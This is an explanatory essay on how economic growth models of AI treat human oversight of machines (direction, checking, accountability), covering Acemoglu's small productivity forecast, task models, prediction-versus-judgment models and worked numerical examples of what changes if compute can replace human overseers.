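# The assumption of continued human oversight in economic models of AI

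## How economists model AI, and where a human overseer can enter

Economic models of artificial intelligence are sets of equations that connect what machines can do with output, growth and wages. Economists use them to work out how much AI might add to a country's income, how soon, and who would receive it. The answers cover an extraordinary range. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the literature and found models in which AI lowers the growth rate, models in which growth keeps accelerating, and models in which output becomes infinite at a definite date. (Physics rules out the last, as they note, though an economy might follow such a path for a while.)

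Much of this range comes from which tasks economists leave to people. Many leave them the job of overseeing the machines, which means telling the machines what to do, checking what they have done, and answering for the outcome. Some economists state this assumption explicitly. Others introduce it through a parameter or a source of data, where a reader can easily miss it, and still others let machines do the overseeing too.

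### Production functions, complements and substitutes

A production function gives the output an economy gets from its inputs. The simplest version has two inputs, labor (people's work) and capital (machines, buildings, computers and software), and economists write it as Y = F(K, L). They usually assume that doubling every input doubles output, and that competition makes firms pay each input its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit of it brings. The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, then follows from the function. So an economist who changes how a human input enters the function also changes who gets the income.

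Two inputs are complements if more of one makes the other more useful, but how easily one can replace the other matters most. Trammell and Korinek give left and right shoes as the extreme case of inputs that can't replace each other. A million left shoes and ten right ones make ten pairs. Perfect substitutes are the opposite extreme, and buyers take whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily inputs replace each other. If the price of an input falls by 1% relative to the others, buyers raise the relative quantity they use by σ%. It ranges from zero for shoes to infinity for perfect substitutes.

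When σ is below 1, an input that becomes plentiful loses value faster than its quantity grows, so its owners end up with a smaller share of income. Food is an example, since people spent a much larger share of their incomes on it when it was scarce. When σ is above 1, the plentiful input gains share, as factory goods did at the expense of handmade ones after the Industrial Revolution. A σ below 1 also means that a fixed amount of one input limits total output to a finite level, however much the economy has of the other. When σ is exactly 1, the economy still needs some of each input, but output no longer has this limit.

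Economists have estimated σ between capital and labor many times, and almost always find it below 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a survey of estimates that favors a mean of 0.3, and individual studies with values from 0.4 to 0.7. It also notes that the share of American private-business income going to information technology fell from about 4.3% at the height of the dot-com years to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously since 2000, as one would expect if σ is below 1. All of this evidence concerns workers and machines in general, and none of it measures how far extra AI output can make up for missing human checks. An economist who uses 0.3 or 0.5 for that purpose is using an estimate of a different quantity.

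### Task models

A model with only two inputs can't show a machine taking over part of a job, so economists use a task model, in which making anything means completing many tasks, each done by either people or machines. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2024), in *Tasks At Work*, trace the approach to a 1998 paper by Joseph Zeira and use a smartphone as an example. People or machines have to design the phone, make the chip, battery and camera, assemble them, control quality, track stock, and advertise, ship and sell the phone.

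In Jones and Tonetti's version, people and machines are perfect substitutes within any one task, so the amount of the task that gets done is the sum of their contributions. A firm uses whichever costs less, and a task is automated when the firm switches from workers to machines. Between tasks, however, σ is below 1, so a surplus of assembled phones does not make up for a lack of batteries. The model therefore includes both substitution and complementarity, since a machine can replace a worker in one task and, by making that task's output abundant, raise the value of the tasks that other workers still do.

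Economists call an essential task that limits total output a weak link. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post on Charles Jones's work, illustrates this with a car. Some of the car's parts could probably withstand 300 miles an hour, but it can go only as fast as its weakest parts allow.

The model can treat oversight like any other task, since planning and quality control are already on the smartphone list, next to assembly. Its forecast depends heavily on whether AI assists the human overseer or replaces them, even if the product is the same, and talk of AI "helping" people tends to blur this difference. Suppose an AI tool lets a phone inspector check twice as many phones an hour. This raises the productivity of labor in a task that people still do, and Acemoglu and colleagues find that such changes have fairly small effects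 on wages and may raise or lower the labor share. If the AI instead passes or rejects the phones by itself, the task has been automated. In their framework, automation always lowers the labor share and can lower the pay of the people it displaces. They also distinguish two other kinds of change: better machines in tasks that machines already do, and the creation of new tasks.

### Direction, checking and accountability

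Oversight consists of several jobs, and machines could take over some, all or none of them. For example, a firm might use AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long pieces of work by themselves, to write its software. A manager decides that the agents should build a new billing page this month and leave the search function alone. This is direction, which means choosing goals and deciding which projects or problems to take on. An engineer then reads the code, runs tests, and tries the page on a few unusual customer accounts. This is checking, which some economists call verification, and it means finding out whether the work is correct and does what the firm wanted. If the page still overcharges ten thousand customers, the firm has to refund them and may end up in court. This is accountability, the position of the person or company that must answer for the outcome legally or financially.

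*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes much the same arrangement as a "sandwich", with human intent on top, machine execution in the middle, and human verification and underwriting (taking on the financial risk) at the bottom.

The three jobs differ in how much human time they take. An engineer who reads every line needs twice as long for twice as much code, so this kind of checking can easily become a weak link. Direction may need much less time, since one decision to build a billing page can set off a week of work by the agents or a year of it. Accountability may take no time on most days. A company can be liable for a million lines of code that no employee has read, and many firms would accept that if the expected damages were small enough. Humans can therefore remain accountable without being busy, and a model in which overseers' hours limit growth must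 assume that they stay busy.

### How a human role gets into a model

The least visible way for human oversight to enter a model is through the data. An economist may estimate how much AI raises productivity from trials in which workers used an AI assistant and corrected its mistakes. The estimate is sound for that arrangement, but a forecast based on it assumes a worker is present, even though the worker appears in none of the equations. Economists can't learn from such trials what happens when the AI works alone. Calibrating a model to past automation carries a similar risk, because people managed the machines for most of that time.

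A second way for a human overseer to enter a model is through a set of tasks that machines never do. Jones and Tonetti have a parameter for such tasks and run their model with and without them. Their examples of work likely to stay with people for at least several decades include calming an elderly patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal. Hardly any of this work is oversight of AI. A permanent human task can limit output whether or not it involves supervising machines, so the set represents oversight only if the author includes oversight in it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, does include directing the machines, noting that computers invert matrices at great speed but "we humans must still decide what matrix to invert".

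An economist can also write the human directly into the production function, as an input that AI complements and cannot supply. Catalini and colleagues complain that most models treat human judgment this way and take it as given from outside the model. The assumption is at least visible in the equation, but it can still be hard to recognize, because labeling a variable "judgment" or "skill" doesn't explain why a machine could not provide it.

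Law can also make human work essential. If a statute requires a licensed engineer to sign off on a bridge, the engineer's signature is essential even if software finds more errors than the engineer does. In a model, this looks the same as a task that machines cannot do. But whether the requirement lasts depends on legislatures and courts, and better machines do not remove it.

A human overseer could also enter these models through people's preferences. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* uses the term "human-intrinsic" for goods such as concerts, where employing human performers is part of the product. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, makes a related point about Starbucks, which automated more and more of its coffee-making to cut costs and then changed course. Oversight might also be human-intrinsic. A later version of the review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell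 and Korinek 2023) reports Korinek's conjecture that people may stay in demand after full automation as the "ultimate arbiter of values" for AI. Even an economy with no human workers has owners who receive the income and consumers whose wishes determine what is worth producing, so people still direct it in a limited sense. This kind of direction can matter a great deal for who holds power, but it takes few hours and need not limit output.

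### The replacement test

We can test each of these models by assuming that compute (the computing capacity available to run AI) can do the human overseer's job at some finite cost, however high, and then checking which of the model's results still hold.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) models the amount done of each kind of work as the sum of a human and a machine contribution. The human contribution is the labor devoted to the work. The machine contribution is the compute devoted to it divided by α, the number of units of compute needed to do what a person does in one unit of time. If α is infinite, no machine can do the work. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence as the state in which every α is finite, so that AI systems need no "human input, guidance, or effort". This definition concerns only what is feasible, and a firm may well keep a human checker because the compute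 would cost more than the wage.

If oversight is holding back a growing economy, human overseers become more and more valuable, and their wages rise. A machine that can do the job at any finite cost, however high, will therefore eventually be cheaper than a human. Trammell and Korinek make this argument for work in general. As long as machines could do all of it at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable.

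How long "eventually" takes depends on α and on how fast compute grows. A model may fail the test and still describe the next ten years well. The test shows which results depend on the human being irreplaceable, but not when or whether a replacement will arrive.

The test is also harder to apply to law and preferences than to skill. Restrepo thinks that a high α covers even the "human touch", because enough compute can make up for its absence. Few parents, for example, would refuse a vastly better doctor for their sick child because it was a machine. This argument is persuasive where people want a result, as in medicine, but weaker for a concert, where a machine's performance is a different product. Most of the software firm's customers presumably want a billing page that works and don't mind who checked it, so for them checking resembles medicine. A citizen who wants people to decide what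 AI is for may want this for its own sake, and then no amount of compute can replace it. Where a law requires a human, we also have to assume that the law has changed.

### A worked example

Suppose that output Y combines execution, E, which AI does, with oversight, O, which people do. Let σ be 0.5 and give oversight a weight of 5%. The production function is then

Y = 1 / (0.05/O + 0.95/E)

and with E = O = 1 output is 1, of which overseers earn 5%. These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic. They show what is at stake and are no forecast.

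If execution grows without limit while oversight stays at 1, the term 0.95/E approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.05, which is 20. Unlimited free execution therefore makes this economy at most 20 times richer. If oversight and execution both rise a thousandfold, output does too.

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. If 5% of tasks stay with people, the ceiling under Jones and Tonetti's general formula is the starting output multiplied by 20 raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). That is about 3.6 times the starting output at their preferred σ of 0.3, and 8,000 times at 0.75. At 1 there is no ceiling.

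To apply the replacement test, we assume that AI can also oversee, but that a unit of oversight takes 100 times as much compute as a unit of execution. People still supply their one unit of oversight, and the economy divides its compute between oversight and execution to maximize output.

| Units of compute | Output if only people can oversee | Overseers' share of income | Output if compute can oversee too | People's share of income |
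|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 34% | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 84% | 19.4 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 98% | 107 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | nearly 100% | 980 | 1% |

At 10 units of compute, the two economies are identical, because machine oversight is too inefficient for anyone to use. It becomes worthwhile at about 44 units. Beyond that, output grows with compute without limit, even though the machine overseer needs a hundred times as much compute as the machine worker.

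If human overseers cannot be replaced, they receive nearly all the income of a stagnant economy, and their pay climbs toward 400 times its starting level. If compute can replace them, their pay still rises, but it stops at about 194 times its starting level, because no firm will pay a person more than the cost of the compute that would do the same work. Their share of income peaks near 70% and then falls toward zero. Until that peak, an observer who saw only that overseers' pay was rising could not tell whether compute could replace them.

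## Acemoglu's forecast of small gains, and the promise of new tasks for people

Human oversight can enter a forecast through its data alone, as it does in the best-known low forecast of AI's effects. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) estimated that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP), the output growth that extra labor and capital don't explain, by about 0.66% over ten years, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. He took the savings per task from experiments in which people used an AI tool and dealt with its output, so the savings already account for their time.

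### From a fifth of all tasks to 0.66%

Acemoglu's calculation rests on Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result about how cost savings in one part of an economy affect total factor productivity (TFP). If tasks that make up 10% of GDP become 5% cheaper, TFP rises by about 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. As long as the savings are small, the elasticity of substitution hardly affects the result. Scarce overseers therefore can't act as a weak link in this calculation, however essential they are, and can change the forecast only through its four inputs.

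The first number is the share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI. Eloundou and colleagues had taken 19,265 tasks from O*NET, a database of American occupations, and asked GPT-4 to rate how much of each could be done by language models and software built on them. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed only if its rating was above 50%. After weighting occupations by their total wages, he arrived at 20% of GDP.

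Using AI won't be profitable for all of this work, so the second number is the share for which it is. Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of the tasks exposed to computer vision, the analysis of images by machines. Acemoglu had no such estimate for language models, so he applied the 23% to all the exposed tasks, warning that this was "not an innocuous step", and got 20% × 23% = 4.6% of GDP.

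For the third number, the labor cost that AI saves in an affected task, he averaged a 40% saving in a writing experiment and a 14% saving in customer support, which gives 27%. The fourth adjusts for the fact that tasks also use capital, whose cost he leaves unchanged. Labor accounts for 53.5% of costs in the exposed work, so the total saving per task is 27% × 53.5%, or 14.4%. The whole forecast is then

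0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

or 0.66%.

Acemoglu then lowered his forecast because he thinks the experiments covered tasks that are unusually easy for AI to learn. In an easy task, such as boiling an egg or writing a common subroutine, anyone can see whether the result is right. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard because the cause depends on the patient's history in complicated ways and there is no large record of correct diagnoses to learn from. AI has to learn such tasks mostly by imitating people, and he expects it to end up about as good as the average person. He assumed a labor saving of 7% for hard tasks, although he wrote that the actual savings were impossible to know because AI had barely affected most of these tasks. This change brings the forecast below 0.53%, which at a 7% saving requires a little over a quarter of the affected work to be hard.

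Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably an upper bound. Few American firms had invested in AI when he wrote, and firms often need many years to reorganize around a new technology before they benefit from it.

### The people in the experiments

Noy and Zhang (2023) gave workers from various white-collar occupations writing tasks like those in their own jobs, such as press releases and brief reports, each meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. One group could use ChatGPT-3.5, and the researchers confirmed that hardly anyone in the other group used it. The first group finished 40% faster on average, and evaluators scored its work 18% higher. Acemoglu leaves this quality gain out of his baseline.

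In the customer-support study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) examined a real company as it gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies to employees chatting with customers. Employees could paste the suggestions into the chat. Those with the tool resolved customers' problems about 14% faster on average than those without it, with a slight and statistically insignificant fall in quality. Less expert employees gained the most, and the top fifth gained nothing, perhaps because reading the suggestions took experts as much time as it saved or because the suggestions contained nothing new to them.

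A third experiment found a larger effect. Peng and colleagues (2023) asked freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 55.8% faster. Acemoglu excluded this result from his baseline because the task was well defined and Copilot had trained on a lot of similar code. Including it raises the average labor saving to 36% and the forecast to 0.89%.

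Acemoglu is open about people's role in directing and checking the work. He divides programming into planning, writing subroutines, putting them together, debugging, and assessing whether the program achieves its aims. Copilot takes over some of the subroutines, and humans are "still needed for the other subtasks, including planning, debugging and checking". Writers likewise use ChatGPT's drafts "with some verification and modification". The section on data makes this human role clear, but the assumption is harder to see in the ten-year forecast, where only the 27% appears.

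With a saving of 27%, workers still spent 73% of the original time. Part of that went to instructing the AI and reading and correcting its output, and part to work done without the AI. Acemoglu has no figures for how much time went to each. All three experiments used early systems that offered text or code to a person, and none tested an agent doing a whole job.

### The same calculation without a reviewer

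If AI did all of every affected task as well as a person with an AI assistant, and cost a tenth of the wages it replaced, the labor saving would be 90%. This scenario is not a forecast, but it illustrates how much the estimated gains depend on keeping a person in the task. The table also varies the share of tasks exposed to AI and the share of those where AI is profitable, and keeps labor's share of costs at 53.5%.

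| Case | Exposed share of GDP | Profitable share | Labor cost saved | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's baseline | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Larger exposed share | 60% | 23% | 27% | 2.0% |
| No reviewer | 20% | 23% | 90% | 2.2% |
| Larger exposed share, no reviewer | 60% | 23% | 90% | 6.6% |
| The same, with AI profitable more often | 60% | 50% | 90% | 14% |

Removing the person from the affected tasks more than triples the forecast, a slightly larger increase than the one from tripling the exposed share. (Hulten's approximation is too rough for the last row, where an exact calculation at constant wages, with σ at 0.5, gives about 19%.) If the AI could take over only half the time people still spend on these tasks, at negligible cost, the baseline would rise to 1.6%.

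Still, Acemoglu's forecast is small mainly because he expects AI to affect only 4.6% of GDP within ten years. Even if AI did all the affected work at no cost, TFP would rise by only 2.5%, so dropping the assumption of human oversight would still leave a modest forecast.

The fraction of tasks affected depends partly on the saving per task, however. A firm that can save 90% of the labor cost of a task will adopt AI in many places where saving 27% would not have covered the cost of installing it. Acemoglu wrote that only a larger fraction of affected tasks would make a "sizable difference" to his results. That is true while a person remains in each task, but if the person is no longer needed, the larger saving per task also makes a sizable difference and probably increases the fraction.

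The table leaves out any losses from removing the reviewer. If unreviewed work contains mistakes that lead to refunds or lost customers, the real saving is below 90%, and in some tasks it could be below 27%.

### Higher forecasts from the same formula

Using Acemoglu's formula, Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, arrived at a forecast ten times as high. Their preferred inputs are

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

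which is 6.8% over ten years, or about 0.68 percentage points a year. The combinations of inputs that they consider plausible range from 0.07 to 1.24 points. They also made a separate estimate from history. If AI does as much for productivity growth as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3 points a year, and if it does as much as computers did in the United States around 2000, 0.8 points.

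Most of the gap between Aghion and Bunel's estimate and Acemoglu's comes from the first two inputs. The 60% comes from a study that rated exposure by the abilities a job requires instead of by its tasks, and it measures a share of tasks, while the formula needs a share of GDP. Aghion and Bunel assume that the two shares are similar. Their case on the second input is better supported. The 23% reflects the cost of computer vision at the time of the study, and they point out that keeping it fixed for ten years means assuming that AI gets no cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22% a year, as they had in recent years, about half of the exposed tasks become profitable to automate. Acemoglu answers that computing is only one of the costs, and that programming and data won't become cheaper at the same rate. This is a good reason to expect a share below 50%, though it hardly justifies keeping the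 share at 23%.

For labor savings, Aghion and Bunel rely on the same three experiments as Acemoglu. But they take 14% as the first-month effect in customer support and about 25% as the lasting one, and they keep the programming study in the average. Although the two forecasts differ tenfold, both assume that people use AI tools and review their output. They differ mainly over how widely people will use the tools.

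Later work estimates larger savings. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments in which people used AI for consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and each year of progress in AI models cut the time per task by 8%. The paper projects this trend forward to a productivity gain of 175% per task, then multiplies that by an exposed share of 19.9% and a labor share of 57% to get about 20% over ten years. The calculation should use the fall in labor cost per unit instead of the productivity gain. A worker who becomes 175% more productive makes 2.75 times as much per hour, which cuts that cost by 64% and lowers the result to about 7%. The paper also doesn't adjust for the share of exposed tasks where AI would be profitable, and using Acemoglu's figure of 23% would lower the result further, to 1.7%. The trend is still useful evidence because it suggests that the time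 a person spends on each task keeps falling as models improve, even while the person remains involved.

The MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs, publishes these inputs side by side in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* and lets readers choose their own. It also includes three scenarios from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which add 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% to TFP over six years. In the highest scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, handles 60% of the cases within those tasks, and cuts the cost of each case by 55%. An OECD paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, estimates gains of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year, between Acemoglu's estimate and that of Aghion and Bunel.

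Acemoglu has not raised his estimate. The journal version of his paper kept the 0.66% figure, and in a June 2026 interview, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he gave roughly 0.55% over a decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated. He said truly large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near. His forecast therefore depends on AI remaining unreliable at much of what people do.

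His description of the affected work has changed, however. In 2024 the 4.6% included tasks where AI only assists a worker. In a July 2026 essay, published in Chinese as Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), he expects that AI could completely take over less than 5% of work within ten years. If AI completely took over 5% of work at a tenth of the wage cost, his formula would give about 2.4%, over four times the figure he gave Lichtenberg. The 0.55% fits only if people still do most of the work in the tasks that AI affects.

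Economy-wide data can't yet settle who is right. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appeared small so far, and that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. That fits Acemoglu's prediction of small effects, but Aghion and Bunel would also expect little at this stage, since electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity noticeably.

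### How new tasks could keep people employed

All these forecasts concern savings on work people already do. Acemoglu has long argued that workers' fortunes depend more on whether technology also creates new work. In his 2024 model, with σ at 0.5 and capital receiving 40% of income, making every worker 1% more productive at their existing tasks raises wages by only 0.2%. New tasks for people always raise wages in the model, and can raise them a lot.

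The mechanism comes from *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2018). For example, an economy might have 100 tasks, numbered from the simplest and oldest to the newest and most complex. Machines do tasks 1 to 60 and people do 61 to 100. People's advantage over machines grows with the task number. When machines take over task 61, people have 39 tasks left, and labor's share of income falls. If inventors then create task 101, which makes task 1 obsolete, people do the new task and have 40 again. As long as new tasks arrive as fast as machines take over old ones, the boundary between machine and human tasks can move up forever while the labor share stays constant.

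Acemoglu and Restrepo also explain why the two processes might stay in balance. When automation runs ahead, labor becomes cheaper relative to capital. Inventors then gain less from replacing workers and more from creating tasks that employ them, so their effort moves toward new tasks. This correction isn't certain to work. If capital is cheap enough in the long run, the model's economy ends with machines doing everything. (Wages in such an economy depend on what the machines cost.)

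The 2024 forecast includes no gain from new tasks of this kind. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that they are "the real pathway to true human complementarity". But in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* he asked where generative AI's new tasks for people would come from and answered, "I don't think we know those yet". So he presents new tasks as a goal for firms and governments, and doesn't predict that they will arrive.

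### The record since 1940

History gives good grounds for expecting new kinds of work. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared the US Census Bureau's lists of job titles from successive decades and estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. Some of these jobs consist of operating or maintaining new machines, such as wind turbines and remotely piloted vehicles. New titles appeared more often in occupations where inventions increased what workers could produce, and less often where inventions automated the work.

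The balance between automation and new tasks has worsened, however. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) estimated that automation reduced American demand for labor by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks increased it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced demand by 0.70% a year and new tasks increased it by only 0.35%. They inferred these figures from changes in each industry's labor share, since nobody records the creation of tasks. If the inference is right, new tasks had stopped keeping up with automation decades before generative AI.

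A more basic problem with extrapolating from this record is that each earlier machine did a narrow range of things. A power loom couldn't learn to operate a telephone exchange, so when telephones created new work, only people could do it. New tasks went to people because they were the only general learners in the economy, and the 2018 model makes this an assumption by giving people the greatest advantage in the newest tasks. An AI that can learn most kinds of work could take up a new task as soon as it appears, and new tasks would then add to output without adding to employment.

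Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks suggests a reply. Where success is difficult to measure, AI learns mainly from records of people doing the work. A new task has no records, so people would have to do it first, for long enough to produce them. This argument is weaker for systems that can follow a written description of a job they have never seen. But it does show that the future of new tasks depends on how long machines remain unable to do them, which job titles don't show.

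### If the new task is overseeing AI

Overseeing AI is an obvious candidate for a new task, and firms that use agents already need people to do it. Other new work, such as a wind turbine technician's, helps to produce something the economy didn't have before, but a person who checks an AI's code is part of the cost of automating the coding. In Acemoglu's calculation, that cost has already reduced the saving to 27%, so it would be a mistake to count oversight again as a source of productivity, even though it can provide jobs.

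Suppose AI learns this task too. In the 100-task economy, people do 40 tasks because one new task appears each year and people keep it for forty years. If machines master each new task after four years, people eventually have only four, unless new tasks appear ten times as fast. Workers who lose the job of checking code might move to supervising the AI that checks it. That makes up for the lost work only if supervising takes about as many hours as checking did, and only until AI learns to supervise too. Each time this cycle repeats, people can end up with less work.

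Acemoglu's criteria also suggest which parts of oversight AI would learn first. One of his examples of a result that anyone can verify is whether a subroutine runs, so this sort of checking is one of the easy tasks. Checking a diagnosis of a persistent cough is about as hard as making it, because in both cases the doctor lacks a reliable record of what the right answer would have been. Choosing goals is usually hard for the same reason. A firm that spends a year on the wrong product may never find out what the right one would have earned, and an AI that learned from the firm's past decisions would also learn the firm's mistakes. If he is right about how AI learns, people would keep the choice of goals for longer but lose the routine checking early, and that checking takes up most of the hours spent on oversight.

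## Models that divide decisions into machine prediction and human judgment

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) treats AI as a technology for prediction, which means using available information to fill in missing information. It leaves judgment, the work of finding out how much an outcome is worth, to people. Choosing a goal and checking a result both depend on knowing this.

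One of their examples is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Suppose an AI predicts a 5% chance of fraud, and the bank loses $100 if it pays a thief. If refusing an honest customer costs the bank $2, it should refuse the payment. If that customer would respond by taking $20 of future business elsewhere, it should approve. The prediction is the same in both cases, and the bank can't act on it sensibly until someone has worked out the costs of the two mistakes. Judgment in this sense covers much of direction and the part of checking that involves deciding whether a result is what the firm wanted, but it doesn't include accountability.

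### A diagnosis and what it is worth

In textbook decision theory, a person is uncertain about the state of the world but knows the payoff of each action in each state, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Agrawal and colleagues drop the assumption that the person knows every payoff. Their decision-maker has a safe action with a known payoff and a risky action whose payoff in each state may be high or low. AI can reveal which state the world is in. The decision-maker can eventually learn whether the risky action's payoff in a state is high or low by thinking about that state, but this takes time, and delay makes the payoff less valuable.

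For example, a patient has one of two illnesses, equally likely. Waiting is worth 50 to the patient in either case. Surgery is worth 80 or 0, and for each illness separately the chances are even until the doctor works out which it is. (The numbers are invented, and the table leaves out the cost of the doctor's time.)

| Average payoff | No diagnosis | AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor has not worked out what surgery is worth | 50 | 50 |
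| Doctor has worked it out for both illnesses | 57.5 | 65 |

A doctor with judgment but no diagnosis operates only if surgery is worth 80 for both illnesses, which happens a quarter of the time. With a diagnosis, the doctor operates whenever surgery is worth 80 for the illness the patient has, which is half the time. Better prediction therefore doubles the gain from judgment, from 7.5 to 15.

The diagnosis is worth nothing on its own, because the average value of surgery is still 40 whichever illness the patient has. This result, which makes the human look indispensable, depends on assuming that the doctor starts with no idea how the value of surgery differs between the illnesses. Real doctors usually know a good deal about that before they see a patient, so a diagnosis alone is useful to them.

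Prediction and judgment aren't always complements, even here. A diagnosis spares the doctor from thinking about an illness the patient doesn't have. Without a diagnosis, a doctor who thinks very quickly would be willing to consider both illnesses, so thinking even faster would help with two problems instead of one. With these numbers, better prediction lowers the value of further improvements in judgment once the delay from thinking through one illness reduces the payoff by less than about 8%.

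### Reasons to act and reasons to hold back

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) has a simpler model that gives a clearer case of prediction making judgment less valuable. Here the doctor knows that surgery is worth 80 on average for one illness and 0 for the other. For one patient in five, successful surgery would bring an extra benefit worth 40, such as relief from an old injury. For another one in five, it would have a drawback that reduces its value by 40, perhaps because the patient would have to give up a job. Judgment is the ability to notice these benefits and drawbacks.

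| Average gain per patient from noticing | No diagnosis | Perfect AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Extra benefits | 2 | 0 |
| Drawbacks | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |

Without a diagnosis, the doctor normally waits, since surgery averages only 40. If the doctor notices an extra benefit, that average rises to 60 and the doctor operates instead. If the doctor notices a drawback, the decision is still to wait. With a perfect diagnosis, the doctor operates on everyone who has the treatable illness. Those patients get the extra benefit whether or not the doctor noticed it beforehand, so only noticing a drawback can change the decision.

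Better prediction thus halves the value of a doctor who is good at noticing both. But if surgery for the wrong illness were worth −15 instead of 0, better prediction would double the doctor's value, from 0.5 per patient without the diagnosis to 1 with it. Whether AI raises the value of human judgment therefore depends on the stakes of the particular decision.

In this model, AI makes people bolder, and the ability to see a reason to stop becomes more valuable. This kind of judgment is closer to checking than to setting goals. Agrawal and colleagues then consider a person who is responsible for many kinds of decisions and notices drawbacks less reliably as they monitor more kinds. The person does best to concentrate on the decisions where hidden features matter most and let the AI's prediction settle the others, including some where human review would have improved the outcome. If high-stakes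 decisions become more common, the person focuses on fewer kinds of decisions and leaves more to the machine. A good deal of work therefore goes unreviewed, even though the model assumes that human judgment is never wrong and that only people have it.

### Human by assumption or by definition

In the 2019 chapter, Agrawal and colleagues define judgment as a process of finding payoffs. A machine could in principle carry out this process, but they state in a footnote that "we assume that only humans can do judgment". Their reason is that AI could infer what people value only through simple experiments in closed settings. This is a claim about the technology of the time, so it could become false as the technology changes.

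The 2018 paper comes closer to making judgment human by definition. Agrawal and colleagues define judgment "in the negative", as an intervention that nobody can describe well enough to put into code, so anything a machine learns to do stops being judgment. On this definition, people will keep judgment whatever happens to AI, but it doesn't indicate how much work they will have left.

They acknowledge that the remaining work might shrink. Each time a doctor overrules an AI because of a drawback it missed, the decision becomes data, and with enough of these decisions the AI can predict the drawback itself. They expect this process to be slow for rare events and where privacy restricts data, and they add that workers have a reason to sabotage the training of their replacements. In a podcast interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb agreed that "in principle,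 with enough data, you can learn to predict judgment", with people moving up to higher-level decisions. He named two obstacles: tastes change, and nobody observes what would have happened after a different choice. Andrey Fradkin, one of the hosts, replied that humans have the second problem too. Humans also have little experience of rare events, since a manager facing a once-in-a-generation crisis hasn't seen many of them either.

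The 2019 chapter also has a version in which machines take over some judgment. For example, there might be 100 situations, ordered from common to rare. Programmers know the right response to the 40 most common ones, so machines handle them. AI can recognize the next 30, but a person has to decide what to do. It can't tell the last 30 apart, so everyone uses a safe default, which a machine can apply as well as a person. If AI learns to recognize ten more situations, people have 40 to judge instead of 30. If programmers then study those decisions and encode 25 of them, people have 15. The amount of human work depends on how fast AI learns to recognize situations compared with how fast programmers learn the right responses, much like Acemoglu and Restrepo's race between new tasks and automation. The rarest cases can also go to machines early, because nobody knows how to improve on the default.

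If compute can work out payoffs at some finite cost, as the replacement test supposes, diagnosis still doubles the gain from knowing what surgery is worth, from 7.5 to 15. But a machine can then supply both the diagnosis and that knowledge, and its cost caps the doctor's pay. The papers show that prediction and judgment complement each other, which implies that AI complements people only as long as people alone can do one of the two.

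### Finding the next improvement

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), named after Steve Jobs's description of the computer, divides judgment into two kinds. Payoff judgment is the ability to turn a successful piece of work into value, as when a doctor knows which treatment suits a diagnosis. Opportunity judgment is the ability to see what could be started or improved. Both are separate from implementation skill, the ability to carry out the work itself, which the tool replaces.

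In the simplest version, a product designer improves a design in rounds. In each round the designer spots a possible improvement with probability γ, and the work ends the first time they fail to spot one. If each improvement is worth M after subtracting the cost of effort, the expected value of the whole process is

V = M × γ/(1 − γ)

A designer with γ = 0.9 makes nine improvements on average, and one with γ = 0.5 makes one. If design software doubles M from 1 to 2, the better designer gains 9 and the other gains 1. The tool always raises M in this model, so it always complements opportunity judgment.

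A better tool may or may not make payoff judgment more valuable, because people put in less effort when they have one. If a doctor with an AI examines patients so casually that diagnoses become less accurate overall, knowing the right treatment for each diagnosis is worth less than before. In the particular equations the paper uses to study wages, the tool's help and the lost effort cancel exactly, and the value of the tool doesn't depend on payoff judgment.

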